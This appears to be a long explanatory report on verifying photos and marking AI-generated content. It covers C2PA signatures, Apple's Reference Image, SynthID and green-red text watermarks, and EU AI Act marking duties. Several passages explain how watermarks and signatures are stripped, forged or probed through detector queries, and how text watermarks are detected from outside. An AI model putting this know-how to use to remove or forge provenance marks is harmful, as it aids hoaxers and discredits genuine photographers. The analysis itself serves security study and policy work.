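1. It calculates a *hash* of the picture, a short number derived from the file's data. Changing a single pixel produces a completely different hash.
2. It records *assertions* about the picture, such as which device took it and when.
3. It ties the assertions and the hash together in a *claim* and signs this with the private key.
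4. It packs everything into what C2PA's *Content Credentials*, the technical specification, calls a *manifest*, and attaches this to the file. A trusted timestamp can later show that the certificate was still valid when the camera signed.

Young and colleagues describe how the viewer's program checks a picture. It finds the manifest, verifies the signature, and checks that the signer has a valid certificate and is on a list of trusted signers. It also recalculates the picture's hash and compares it with the one in the manifest. If someone has altered a pixel since the camera signed the picture, the hashes don't match. A photographer who wants to crop the picture can use editing software that adds a signed record of the change.

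This check doesn't require a closed detector. The method and the public key can be published, and anyone can run the program as often as they like without learning how to sign a fake. This is an advantage over banknote features and AI watermarks, where someone who studies the detector may learn how to fool it.

A signed record can also help defend a real photograph. Young and colleagues describe an attack in which someone makes a trivial change to a genuine picture with an AI editor, then cites the resulting watermark as proof that the scene is fake. A detector that finds only the watermark would appear to confirm this false claim. If the signed record includes a small copy of the original and the location of the edit, viewers can see how little has changed.

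### What a valid signature doesn't prove

The easiest attack is to remove the manifest, for example by taking a screenshot. This doesn't turn a fake into a signed photograph, so it is less useful to a hoaxer than removing an AI watermark. It harms the honest photographer, whose picture loses its proof. Young and colleagues suggest adding a watermark that contains a reference number, so that a program can retrieve the lost manifest from a database. But if someone has also cropped the picture, the hash no longer matches, and the program can't confirm that the rest of it is unchanged.

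A hoaxer who wants a signed fake has to get a trusted device to sign it, and this has already happened. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, describe how Adam Horshack used a Nikon Z6 III camera to sign an AI image. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in late 2025. When the researchers later checked the image with two approved programs, Adobe's still reported a valid signature and the other reported an invalid one, but neither mentioned the revocation. C2PA makes checking for revocation optional to protect privacy, since asking an outside server about a certificate can reveal which picture someone is looking at.

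Young and colleagues conclude that a conventional offline camera can't provide high confidence unless its hardware includes a protected area for signing. A camera is hard to secure because the attacker may own it. A central bank can lock up its printing plates, but a camera maker has to sell its signing equipment to the public.

Golaszewski and colleagues also altered the location in a photograph from Google's Pixel 10 Pro without breaking the signature. The phone leaves the location out of the protected data, and the program they used to check the picture displayed the false one. They could also replace trusted timestamps undetected. Signatures can stop working even without an attack. A picture from an Arizona government trial passed the signature check in January 2025, but the same file failed a year later. The researchers report that Google's phone and version 2.3 of the standard incorporated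 some of their suggestions, but that version 2.4, from April 2026, addressed none of their remaining concerns. Most of these faults are repairable, but for now they are good reasons not to rely on a C2PA signature alone in court.

Better engineering can't stop a signer from making false statements. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) stresses that a valid signature shows who signed a statement and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the statement is true. A file can therefore contain an AI watermark and a validly signed record that contradicts it. This is less of a problem for money, because a €20 note is worth €20 if the ECB's system issued it, whereas a photograph from a trusted camera may still show a staged scene.

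Someone can also display an AI picture on a good monitor and photograph it, and the camera will sign the result. According to Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution*, the company's technology can check whether the subject was three-dimensional or a flat image on a display. That makes the trick harder, but it doesn't detect a scene staged with actors.

### Proof without a name

A signature that identifies the camera could also identify the photographer, which is similar to the objection to printers' tracking dots. Apple designed its Reference Image system, announced in September 2026, partly to avoid this. In a passage quoted in *Apple's Verified Photography System* (Schneier, 2026), the company argues that photographers in conflict zones shouldn't have to give up their anonymity to prove that a picture is real.

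Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, explains how the feature works. Each camera sensor creates its own private key in the factory. In a special mode, the sensor signs the raw data before any software can process it, and the phone's security chip signs details such as the zoom setting. The signed file stays on the phone as a "digital negative". If the owner later chooses to "develop" it, Apple's servers check the signatures, turn the raw data into a viewable picture and sign that with Apple's own key. Because every finished picture carries the same Apple signature, viewers can't tell which phone took it.

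Apple also runs an AI model that judges whether the raw data looks like the output of one of its sensors. Apple keeps this detector's method secret, so the system has a public check and a hidden one, as a banknote does. If a sensor's pictures look increasingly wrong, Apple can revoke them all. Phones check pictures against a list of revoked ones stored on the device, which avoids the privacy problem that led C2PA to make such checks optional. Gregory notes that Apple's technical paper doesn't specify whether its fraud analysis looks for photographed screens.

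The photographer is anonymous to the public, but Apple has to keep a private record of which sensor took which picture so that it can revoke pictures. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports that developers objected to this dependence on Apple's cloud. A reader of Schneier's blog suggested that someone could compromise a journalist's phone so that Apple would revoke its genuine pictures. Another reader quoted Apple's warning that a photo shared before it is developed may contain the phone's serial number.

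### Who signs pictures, and who doesn't

By late 2026 a photographer could buy a signing camera from several manufacturers. Young and colleagues list models from Nikon, Leica and Canon, as well as Google's Pixel 10. In December Sony opened its Camera Verify service, previously for news organisations, to individual photographers. Stout's *Sony Camera Verify now widely available* reports that they need a licence and a compatible camera. The service covers still photographs but not video. Apple's system works only on the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max, and MacRumors' *iPhone 18 Pro Introduces 'Apple Reference Image' to Verify Photo Authenticity* (2026) notes that users have to opt in. From 2028, California is due to require new cameras and phones sold there to offer some record of origin, but photographers will not have to use it.

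Most genuine photographs are therefore still unsigned, and a missing signature means very little. The earlier calculation can be turned round to show when that would change. If s is the share of genuine pictures with a camera signature, and no AI picture has one, then

P(AI | no signature) = a / (a + (1 − a)(1 − s))

If a is again 0.3, the chance that an unsigned picture is not genuine is 30% when 1% of genuine pictures are signed, 46% when half are, and 98% when 99% are. Banknotes have a very high s because the authorities control the production of every genuine note. Susser and colleagues likewise argue that removing signed metadata is a disadvantage only if viewers treat its absence as suspicious, which requires nearly everyone to use it.

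Before that point, people with genuine but unsigned pictures could struggle to be believed. Young and colleagues warn that viewers may become more sceptical of unsigned content as signatures spread, and give the example of witnesses who film atrocities without a signing device. If 90% of genuine pictures carried a signature, an editor who rejected every unsigned picture would be right about four times out of five. The editor would also reject 70 genuine photographs in every 1,000 pictures, many of them probably from people with old or cheap phones.

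## How AI watermarks work and what a closed detector protects

Anyone can safely check a camera's digital signature, because the public key that verifies it can't create a new one. The AI watermarks in wide use separate checking from creating less cleanly. Someone with a complete detector can use it to test ways of removing the mark and, with some designs, to forge it, so the companies behind these watermarks keep parts of their detectors secret. How well secrecy protects a watermark depends on how the mark gets into the content and what the detector measures.

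### An image watermark, step by step

SynthID's image version adds its mark to a finished picture, whichever model made it. As Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025) explain in *SynthID-Image*, it uses two neural networks. The *encoder* takes a picture and returns a copy with slightly different pixels. The *decoder* takes any picture and returns a score, which should be high if the encoder has marked it. Google DeepMind trained the two together, roughly like this:

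1. The encoder marks a picture. The training program penalises it if the copy looks too different from the original.
2. The program alters marked and unmarked pictures at random, for example by compressing, rotating or cropping them.
3. The decoder scores the altered pictures, and the program adjusts both networks to make wrong decisions rarer.

After many rounds of training, the encoder produces a pattern that the decoder can still find in a damaged picture. Nobody chooses the pattern by hand, so it isn't a simple list of pixels to brighten.

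The engineers then set the threshold. They can do this by running the decoder on n unmarked pictures that it has never seen and comparing each new picture with them:

p = (1 + number of unmarked pictures that score at least as high) / (n + 1)

Suppose the engineers use 9,999 unmarked pictures, and four of them score at least as high as the new one. Then p is 5/10,000, or 0.05%. If the engineers want a false positive rate of at most 0.1%, the detector should report the new picture as marked. The guarantee holds only if uploaded pictures resemble the ones used to set the threshold. Gowal and colleagues also describe a detector that declines to answer in doubtful cases, but Google's public site has only two possible answers and doesn't offer that option.

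The mark can also carry a message, called a *payload*. SynthID-O, the variant for outside partners, fits 136 bits into a 512 by 512 pixel picture, enough to record which company or model made the picture. The decoder calculates the detection score separately, so it can find the mark even when damage has made the payload unreadable.

Some other watermarks work during generation, by influencing the random numbers an image model starts from. They need not reduce the quality of the picture. But they depend on the model, so Google would have needed a new detector for every model and version. Adding the mark after generation lets one detector cover them all. The disadvantage is that a picture briefly exists in two nearly identical versions, marked and unmarked, and anyone who obtains both can study the difference.

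### What Google's tests measured

Google tested whether people could see the mark by asking raters to look for flaws in AI-generated pictures, some marked and some not. It collected 10,000 ratings for each of eight watermarking methods, and SynthID-O added the fewest visible flaws. During development, the team used a harder test in which team members compared marked and unmarked versions side by side. The aim was for them to pick out the marked one only 40% to 60% of the time, which is close to guessing.

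To test detection, the researchers applied 30 everyday alterations to 10,000 watermarked photographs. SynthID-O detected 99.98% of them when the strength of each alteration was random, and 99.72%, the figure Rijo reported, at the most severe settings. Its detection rate was lowest, at 98.06%, when severe alterations were combined. The best of the other methods detected 83% across all severe alterations and 56% on the combinations.

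Two of the competing methods came from Meta's researchers, and both did badly when alterations changed a picture's geometry. At the most severe settings, one detected 76% of marked pictures and the other 52%. Reuters similarly found that Meta's public tool missed some cropped images. However, that tool reads a watermark called Content Seal, according to EBU Spotlight, and this watermark may differ from the research versions.

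These results are impressive for accidental damage, but they don't measure resistance to deliberate removal, which Gowal and colleagues treat as a separate and largely unsolved problem. The photographs also came from a standard research collection. Logos, pixel art and nearly uniform images are harder to mark invisibly, and a provider may choose to leave some unmarked.

The 0.1% false positive rate is an average over the severe alterations, so it may be higher for some of them.

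### A watermark in the choice of words

A watermark is harder to hide in finished text than in a digital image, because an image contains a lot of noise that people can't see, while readers notice almost any change to a sentence (Goedecke, 2026, *Text AI watermarks will always be trivial to remove*). But a watermark can be added while a language model is generating the text. The model often has several good ways to continue a sentence, and the watermark can influence which one it picks.

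The model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, then picks one at random according to these probabilities. In the best-known watermarking design, which *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2024) describes, a program uses the secret key and the preceding token to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens, seemingly at random, and makes the green ones slightly more likely. It makes a new division for each token.

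A detector with the key recreates each division and counts the green tokens. If half the vocabulary is green each time, unmarked text should contain about half green tokens. For n tokens, of which G are green, the detector calculates

z = (G − n/2) / √(n/4)

This is how many standard deviations the count is from its expected value. A threshold of 3 gives a false positive rate of about one in 740, as in the pixel example. Suppose the watermark raises the green share to 65% wherever the model has a free choice.

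| Marked text | Green tokens expected | z | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 tokens, free choice | 16 | 1.5 | about 8% |
| 100 tokens, free choice | 65 | 3.0 | about half |
| 400 tokens, free choice | 260 | 6.0 | over 99.9% |
| 400 tokens, four in five fully predictable | 212 | 1.2 | about 4% |

Watermarks are easier to detect in longer text because the surplus of green tokens grows in proportion to n, while chance variation grows only with its square root. Predictable text weakens the signal because it leaves no word choice for the watermark to influence. For example, a model that completes "The capital of France is" should write "Paris" whether the word is green or red. Google DeepMind (2024) acknowledges that its text watermark is weaker on factual prompts and after thorough rewriting or translation.

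Replacing one token can also change the colour of the next, because each token's colour depends on the one before it. If someone replaces half the tokens in the 400-token text at random, only about a quarter of the tokens will be unchanged and still follow an unchanged token. The expected green count falls to 215 and z to 1.5. Designs that use several preceding tokens make the divisions harder for outsiders to learn, but edits damage their watermarks more.

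Google's text watermark uses a different method, which Science News Explores' *Google now adds watermarks to all its AI-generated content* describes as a tournament. The program draws several candidate words using the model's own probabilities, and the key gives each one a random score. The candidates are then compared in pairs until one remains. In a simplified version with one round and two different candidates, each is equally likely to score 0 or 1 and the higher score wins, so the winner scores 1 three times out of four, compared with half the time in unmarked text. If both candidates are the same word, the tournament has no effect. The detector averages the scores over the whole text.

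Google tested watermarking on nearly 20 million Gemini responses, and Columbia Journalism Review reports that users were equally satisfied with marked and unmarked answers. Users rated the answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, so the test could have missed subtle changes in the writing, but a serious loss of quality would probably have shown up in the ratings.

Without a watermark, a provider could try checking how likely its own model was to write a given text. Goedecke objects that this would wrongly flag too many people who write like the model. It would also be expensive, because the provider would have to run the text through every model it offers.

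### Four secrets

A watermarking company can keep four different things from outsiders. The table shows how the SynthID image watermark treats each.

| Possible secret | SynthID for images | What outsiders could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| The algorithm, or general method | Published in outline | Know what kind of mark to expect and build a similar system |
| The key | Secret | Read hidden information, and often write it |
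| The detector's code and weights | Secret | Run unlimited tests on their own computers and see how each score arises |
| The right to query the detector | Open to the public, with limits | Find out whether a particular file triggers it |

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a system should stay secure even if an opponent knows everything about it except the key. Engineers still use this principle to judge such arrangements. A method is hard to keep secret because many people have to know how the system works, some of them will talk, and other people will work it out from the equipment. A company can replace a leaked key in minutes, but it has to design a new system to replace a leaked method.

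Much banknote security fails this test. The EURion rings have no key, and central-bank features depend partly on counterfeiters not knowing they exist. Even Adobe could not see the algorithm in the central banks' software, yet Murdoch learned to evade detection just by running the software.

Google's text watermark comes closer to Kerckhoffs's ideal, because Google has released the code for other companies to use and each can choose its own key. Reading the code doesn't reveal the key or which words score highly. Keeping the key secret doesn't stop removal, though, since a person can rewrite a paragraph without the code or the key.

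The image watermark is harder to classify. Google has described the method, but the networks' weights largely serve the purpose that a key serves in a simpler system. Leaking the decoder's weights would therefore be far more serious than leaking ordinary software.

It would also be hard to repair, because Google can update the decoder at any time but can't change the mark in a picture it has already released. If Google introduced a new encoder, the detector would still have to recognise billions of pictures with the old mark, and Gowal and colleagues warn that the system could inherit the old version's weaknesses. Central banks have a similar problem when old notes remain valid beside a new series, but they can eventually withdraw the old notes.

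### What an answer gives away

A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, but ten answers can distinguish 1,024 possibilities, and twenty can distinguish more than a million. Suppose an alteration comes in 1,000 strengths, and the detector stops finding the mark once the alteration reaches a certain strength. Someone who always tests the middle of the remaining range can halve it with each answer and find that strength within ten answers.

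A detector that shows its score reveals much more than one that reports only whether the score passes the threshold. If two altered pictures are both detected but one scores 8 and the other 5, an outsider can tell which alteration weakened the mark more.

Query limits slow any method that relies on trial and error. If a method takes 100,000 queries and each account allows 50 a day, one person with one account needs about five and a half years. With 1,000 accounts, it takes two days. The limit therefore works only as well as the company's checks on who is opening accounts. It also has to cover every service that reads the same mark, or people will move from one to another.

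No usable limit on detector queries can stop a hoaxer from checking a finished picture once, because an honest editor needs to run the same check and the company can't tell the two apart. A cash machine would keep a suspect banknote, but the hoaxer still has the picture file after the check.

Outsiders can also test a generator for a watermark without using any detector. Gloaguen and colleagues wrote tests for three families of text watermark that need only ordinary prompts and the model's replies. In experiments with five open-weight models, they detected seven kinds of watermark.

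One family uses a long secret sequence to make the model's random choices and starts each reply at a random point in it. The same prompt and starting point always produce the same reply. If the sequence has k starting points, n requests should produce this many different replies on average:

R(n) = k(1 − (1 − 1/k)ⁿ)

With 256 starting points, 1,000 requests for a story would produce only about 251 different stories. An unmarked model would almost never produce the same story twice if the stories were long enough, so the repetition exposes the watermark.

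To detect the green-and-red design, the researchers asked a model to complete sentences with a random choice from a list, such as fruits. They varied the words just before the choice and the words further back. An unmarked model may also prefer one fruit, but a preference that changes sharply with the last few words and hardly at all with the earlier ones suggests a watermark.

These tests reveal a watermark's existence and some of its settings, but not its key. Knowing the type of watermark can still make it easier for an attacker to remove or forge it later. The tests could also benefit the public, for example by letting a regulator check a provider's claim that it watermarks its text.

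### From internal use to open release

Gowal and colleagues consider three ways of deploying SynthID, and the risks differ a great deal.

The safest arrangement is to keep both the network that adds the watermark and the network that detects it inside the company. Google marks the output of its own models and runs the detector itself, so outsiders see marked pictures but never the unmarked versions. Even if the public can send files to the detector, Google controls how often they can do so and what information they get back.

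The risk increases when Google offers the watermark as a service to other companies. A partner has both the unmarked picture it sends in and the marked one it gets back, and it may also hold some of the secrets. A careless or dishonest employee at any partner could leak them. Google can give each partner its own payload, which would help show where a suspicious picture came from.

If Google published the encoder or decoder, anyone could run it without limits. Gowal and colleagues consider the watermark particularly easy to remove in this case, because an attacker can calculate how each pixel affects the score instead of guessing. The researchers would then put more effort into preventing forgery. An open version could also endanger a closed one from the same family, because an attack developed on the open version may work on the closed one.

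Since the system was described in 2025, Google has gained several corporate partners and opened its public site, so it now has to consider attackers who can obtain more pictures and more detector answers than those of 2025 could. This doesn't mean the defences have failed, because Google designed them to be stronger than it expected to need.

Gowal and colleagues write that perfect security is impossible, and that these defences aim to make large-scale attacks by outsiders too expensive. This could stop a spammer from cheaply removing watermarks from a million pictures, but someone planning a political hoax may be willing to spend a lot on a single picture.

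### Putting the mark on a real photograph

Removing an AI watermark leaves an editor without evidence that an image was AI-generated. A forged watermark is false evidence that can discredit a genuine photograph or make it seem that a company's model produced something offensive.

The trivial AI edit that Young and colleagues describe needs no technical skill, because the editing program adds a genuine watermark to the real photograph. Other forgers copy the watermark itself. *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025), a survey, describes successful attacks on Tree-Ring and Gaussian Shading, two research watermarks that are added while an image is being generated. One attack puts the watermark of an earlier picture on an entirely new one. Another needs only a single watermarked picture to copy from. These results don't show that SynthID is equally vulnerable, since it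 works differently.

SynthID's designers tried to prevent people from copying a watermark from one picture to another by making each mark depend on its picture. A mark taken from a picture of a cat should then fail on a photograph of a politician. This dependence comes from training and isn't mathematically guaranteed, so someone may find exceptions.

They also propose that a provider store a short numerical description, called a *fingerprint*, of each picture it makes in a database. The detector would then accept a mark only if the payload is right and the picture's fingerprint matches a stored one, so a forger would have to imitate both.

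Such a database is hard to run at scale. If an unrelated picture has a one-in-a-billion chance of matching any given entry, a database of ten billion pictures will produce ten false matches per search on average. The provider can delete old entries to reduce false matches, but then it can no longer confirm those pictures. It also has to keep records of what its users make, which some of them won't like.

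### Detectors that anyone could run

A *publicly detectable* watermark would let everyone check for the mark without letting them add it. The obvious way to build one is to hide a digital signature in the content. Fairoze and colleagues have proposed such a design for text, and the basic steps are:

1. The model writes an opening passage, and the provider calculates its hash.
2. The provider signs the hash with a private key. The signature is a string of several hundred bits.
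3. As the model continues, the program chooses words so that a public formula turns them back into these bits.
4. A reader's program recovers the signature from the text and checks it with the public key.

Readers can run this check on their own computers, so no company controls access or sees what they are checking. Nobody can sign a new passage without the private key. This design would satisfy Kerckhoffs's principle with respect to forgery and remove much of the reason for a closed detector.

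A watermark that carries a signature is less robust than an ordinary one. An ordinary watermark produces a score, and the detector can still find it when a third of the signal is missing. A signature is either valid or invalid, and the check fails if one bit of the signature is wrong or if one word changes in the opening passage, because that changes the passage's hash. Engineers can add extra bits to correct errors, but these require a longer text. If text can carry one bit in every two words, a common 512-bit signature needs about 1,000 words before any error correction, so most emails would be too short.

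Pictures have more room, but still not enough for that 512-bit signature. SynthID-O's payload is 136 bits, about a quarter of the length. Under everyday alterations of random strength, the decoder reads 99.59% of the bits correctly. If errors were independent, it would read all 136 bits correctly in 57% of pictures, but all 512 in only 12%. Errors probably cluster in the most damaged pictures, so both percentages would be higher. But a longer payload would be harder to hide and might have more errors per bit. Gowal and colleagues mention public detection with signatures only as future work that will need larger payloads.

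Even mild compression changes a picture's hash. The designer would need a description of the picture that survives compression but changes if a face is replaced. If the description is too tolerant, a forger can alter the picture's meaning and keep the signature.

Publishing an existing decoder would help attackers forge watermarks. The decoder contains no instructions for adding a mark, but an attacker can use it to calculate tiny changes that raise a picture's score above the threshold. A valid signature does not protect a mark from removal, because anyone who can read the hidden bits also knows which words or pixels to change.

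### What outsiders have found

Researchers had strong evidence against earlier watermarks before most companies adopted them. In 2023, TRAILS's *Researchers Tested AI Watermarks—and Broke All of Them* reported that one group had broken every watermark it tested. The important question since then has been whether the large commercial systems do better.

*MarkNull* (2026) describes a test of SynthID on 20 pictures from Google's Imagen 3 generator. The watermark withstood one of the weaker attacks but failed badly against more advanced ones. This is direct evidence against a commercial system, but the sample is small. Even if an attack succeeded on all 20 pictures, its true success rate could plausibly be as low as 86%.

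The researchers also had to ask Gemini whether each picture was marked, because Google hasn't released the detector's code. For part of 2026, a fault made Gemini repeat the result for the first file in a chat, so anyone who tested several pictures in one chat could have got wrong results. Google told Lead Stories (2026) on 16 July that it had fixed the fault. A repeat of the experiment on the public site, with a few hundred pictures, would be much more convincing.

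For text, Omidi, Dong and Wang prove in *Google's LLM Watermarking System is Vulnerable to Layer Inflation Attack* that the average score SynthID uses has a weakness when the tournament has more rounds. They also report an attack that defeats detection completely. A *Nature* editorial quoted in *Columbia Journalism Review* had already called it "comparatively easy" for a determined person to remove a text watermark. Goedecke's "trivial" is fair for someone willing to rewrite the text, but many people who paste in a chatbot's answer won't bother.

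A dispute in April 2026 showed how hard it can be to judge claims about a closed detector. A software developer claimed that they had reverse-engineered SynthID and could strip the watermark from AI images and insert it into other pictures. Google denied this. *Has Google's AI watermarking system been reverse-engineered?* (Weatherbed, 2026), an article in The Verge, answered "Kind of, but not really," but Weatherbed had not tested the developer's tool.

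Google had an obvious reason to deny the claim, and the developer to exaggerate it. Someone independent could have settled the matter by running a fixed set of altered and unaltered pictures through the detector and publishing all the results. Forging the watermark on many different photographs would have been stronger evidence that the developer understood the whole system than removing it. Removal would not have proved this, since a damaged mark looks the same whether or not the attacker knows how it works.

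Google's detector may also produce false positives. Two weeks after Google opened its site, Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, reported that the detector had labelled five images shared by politicians as made or edited with AI. The people who posted them said they weren't. Google updated the detector after the investigation, which suggests it found something to correct.

These five cases don't establish a false positive rate, because nobody knows how many ordinary pictures the detector judged correctly. An editing program may also have added a genuine mark to some of the pictures in these cases without the politicians' knowledge. An outsider with the detector's code could have checked how close the scores were to the threshold. Without the code, the politicians had to rely on Google to investigate its own product. Secrecy made it harder for attackers to study the detector,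 but it also made it harder for people to challenge a result that damaged their reputation.

### What mathematics rules out

However good the engineering, a watermark that works through word choice needs text that can be worded in more than one way. If a user asks for the exact words of a famous poem, there is only one correct answer, so an accurate copy from the model is identical to anyone else's and can't carry a distinguishing mark.

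For images, there is a trade-off between invisibility and robustness. Suppose a mark moves a picture by at most a distance Δ in some numerical description of it, and someone then adds random noise with standard deviation σ in every direction. No detector can separate the marked pictures from unmarked ones with the same noise better than

d′ = Δ/σ

Van der Horst and colleagues used the measure d′ to score people who checked banknotes. If the noise is as large as the mark, d′ is at most 1. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, even a perfect detector with the right key can then find less than 2% of marked pictures. If the mark is five times as large as the noise, the limit rises to about 97%.

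Cleaning up the noisy picture can't restore the lost signal. A good AI model may restore the picture's appearance, but the proof doesn't guarantee this, and the result depends on the model and the picture. The proof also assumes that the watermark changes the picture only slightly. A watermark that influences the whole composition can have a much larger Δ and still look natural, because viewers don't know what the picture would have looked like without it.

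Zhang, Edelman and colleagues proved a broader result in 2023. They assumed that the attacker can judge whether an output is still good, and can make small random changes that often keep it good and could eventually lead to almost any other good output. After enough changes, the output is close to a random choice from all the good ones and no longer depends on the key, so a detector with a low false positive rate will rarely flag it.

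The attacker in this proof doesn't need the algorithm, the key, the detector's code or any right to query it, so withholding all four doesn't prevent the attack. The proof does allow that the changes may take a long time and that the result may be a good picture of something slightly different. The difference matters little to a hoaxer who wants any convincing picture of a senator in hospital, but it matters more to someone who needs a particular document to stay accurate in every detail. As AI models get better at editing and judging pictures, both of the proof's assumptions become more realistic.

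## Legal duties to mark AI content and penalties for removing marks

Lawmakers have told AI companies to mark their output as well as current technology allows, because nobody has built an AI watermark that survives every attack and companies couldn't obey a law that required one. The European Union has the most detailed rules. China, California and India have their own, which differ on whether removing a mark is illegal.

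### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act distinguishes *providers*, which supply AI systems, from *deployers*, which use them. Under Article 50(2), the provider of a system that generates synthetic images, audio, video or text must ensure that the output is "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". The provider must also give people a way to detect the mark. Companies outside Europe have the same duty if people use their system's output in the EU, unless nobody could have expected the output to end up there.

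The methods have to meet four requirements. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) define them roughly like this:

- *Effective* methods find the provider's own marks and let people distinguish its AI content from other content.
- *Reliable* methods are accurate under normal conditions, on everything the system can make.
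- *Robust* methods stay accurate after alterations, including deliberate attacks.
- *Interoperable* methods work across different companies' systems, so that an editor can check a picture without knowing which generator made it.

Robustness against deliberate attacks is a demanding requirement, since researchers have broken many watermarks. But providers only have to meet the requirements as far as is technically feasible, and they may take account of cost and the generally accepted state of the art. If a hoaxer removes a watermark, that therefore doesn't prove the provider broke the law. However, the Commission treats feasibility as objective, so a company can't excuse itself by saying that its own engineers couldn't do what others can.

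The duty to mark AI content has exceptions for standard editing and for changes that don't substantially alter the content. Removing red-eye, reducing noise or adjusting colours doesn't require a mark, but inserting a person into a photograph does if it changes the photograph's meaning. A provider may still mark everything edited with its tool, so a public detector could flag a photo that was only retouched.

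AI summaries of text need a mark, but the Commission lists AI translations among the alterations exempt from marking. Someone could have one system write an article in English and another translate it into French. The English version would need a watermark, but translation weakens text watermarks, and the second provider doesn't have to add a new one. The French article could then circulate unmarked without either provider breaking the law.

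### Deadlines, fines and enforcement

Article 50 of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. An amendment published on 24 July, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) records, gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December to start marking their output. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the extra time didn't cover the Act's other transparency duties. From August, an existing chatbot therefore had to tell people that it was an AI, even if its text carried no watermark until December.

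Nobody has to mark content made before 2 August, so Europe will have a large stock of lawful, unmarked AI pictures for as long as people keep sharing them.

A provider that breaks the rule risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. The lower figure applies to small and medium-sized firms, so a start-up with a turnover of €2 million can be fined at most €60,000. The start-up might be able to absorb that, but JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026) notes that authorities can also order a provider to correct, withdraw or recall its system, generally within 15 working days. A start-up with one product would probably fear such an order more than the fine.

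Enforcement is split between national authorities and the Commission's AI Office. The AI Office is responsible when the same company provides both an AI system and its underlying general-purpose model, as Google does with Gemini. Anyone who has grounds to suspect a breach can complain. Member states had to name their authorities by August 2025, but the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found that the Commission's list of national contact points had only eight of the 27 entries in March 2026.

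No fine or formal case under Article 50(2) seems to have become public. This is weak evidence of how strictly the authorities will act, because generators already in use last summer have had to comply only since 2 December.

### Two layers of marking

The Act doesn't name a marking technique, but companies can find techniques in the voluntary Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content, which independent experts finished in June 2026. The European Commission has confirmed that following the Code is an adequate way to show compliance. Authorities will mainly check whether signatories do what the Code requires. Other companies have to show that their own methods are adequate, and should expect more questions. Following the Code may also reduce a fine, but it doesn't conclusively prove that a company has obeyed the law.

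For most content that people can share online, the Code requires two layers of marking. The first is signed metadata recording that AI made or altered the file. The Code doesn't name a standard, but IPTC, which sets metadata standards for the press, says only C2PA meets the description. The second layer is an imperceptible watermark. A provider may use a single technique instead if it can prove that technique works at least as well. Keeping a database of outputs, or of fingerprints that identify them, is optional and isn't enough on its own.

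Marking pictures with both metadata and a watermark protects well against accidental loss. Suppose reposting strips the metadata from 80% of pictures and destroys the watermark in 2%. If the two losses are independent, only 1.6% of pictures lose both. De Heij recommended varied banknote features for the same reason. But independence is a poor assumption when someone wants to remove the marks, because that person will take a screenshot to strip the metadata and then attack the watermark too.

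Text from a chatbot needs only a watermark, because plain text can't carry metadata. A Word document or PDF can carry metadata, so it needs both. The Code exempts text shorter than 200 tokens, roughly 150 English words, because current methods often can't mark it with even basic reliability.

Text just above the limit can still be hard to detect. With the simplified green-and-red watermark from the previous section, a detector would find about 90% of 200-token texts if the model could choose every word freely, but less than 2% if four words in five were predictable. The limit also exempts from marking much of the text that people use to deceive each other at scale, such as 10,000 fake product reviews of 60 words each.

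Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* that experts rejected some critics' claims that watermarking makes AI writing worse. Their view is consistent with Google's test on Gemini users. In August, Anthropic set out how it would mark text from its Claude chatbot.

### Tests without a pass mark

The European Central Bank tests banknote machines against fixed pass thresholds, but the European Commission's Code has no equivalent. The Code calls for low error rates on varied content but sets no maximum, and it sets no minimum share of marks that must survive cropping or compression.

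Signatories run the tests themselves, before release and regularly afterwards. The tests must cover ordinary damage, such as recompression and photographs of a screen, and plausible attacks, including attempts to copy a mark onto other content. Until the AI Office endorses common methods, signatories may use their own benchmarks. Authorities can ask to see the documentation and try the system.

This lets companies assess themselves generously. A company could report a detection rate of 99% after choosing mild alterations, while a more careful competitor reported 85% on severe ones. But a fixed pass mark would have been hard to choose in 2026. A low one would have let good companies do less than they could, and a high one might have ruled out text watermarks. The ECB could set its pass mark because it knows what a genuine note looks like and has samples of the counterfeits. The Code had neither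 to draw on, but it could have required companies to publish their results on a shared set of pictures.

### The Code's rules on removal

The AI Act doesn't make it an offence for a user to remove a mark. Companies that sign the Code make three promises that address removal.

First, signatories' own systems should keep existing metadata where they can. If someone uploads a labelled AI picture and asks for a different background, the system shouldn't silently drop the picture's metadata. Second, signatories' terms of use or documentation must prohibit people from intentionally removing or tampering with metadata. This requirement has exceptions for legitimate purposes such as security audits and research, and softer rules for open-source releases. Third, signatories promise not to supply or advertise tools meant to circumvent machine-readable marks.

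The second promise mentions only metadata, so a company can comply without forbidding its users to remove watermarks. This is strange, because a screenshot is enough to strip metadata, and people often do it by accident, while someone who removes a watermark almost certainly does so on purpose. A contract also binds only those who agreed to it, so the provider can close the account of a customer who breaks the terms but can't enforce them against someone who finds the picture on social media and removes the marks there.

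The third promise is broader because it covers every kind of machine-readable mark, but businesses that sell watermark removers have little reason to sign. It could matter more for signatories that run app stores or sell advertising, such as Google and Microsoft, if authorities interpret it to include removal tools made by others. Like the EU's ban on counterfeiting tools, it doesn't cover ordinary image editors, which are made for other purposes.

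### Who has signed

By 18 November 2026, the European Commission listed 266 signatories, 103 of which had signed the section on marking. They include Google, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft, Anthropic, Mistral and Black Forest Labs, a German maker of image generators. The National Bank of Romania, which issues banknotes, has signed the section for deployers, promising to label any deepfakes it produces.

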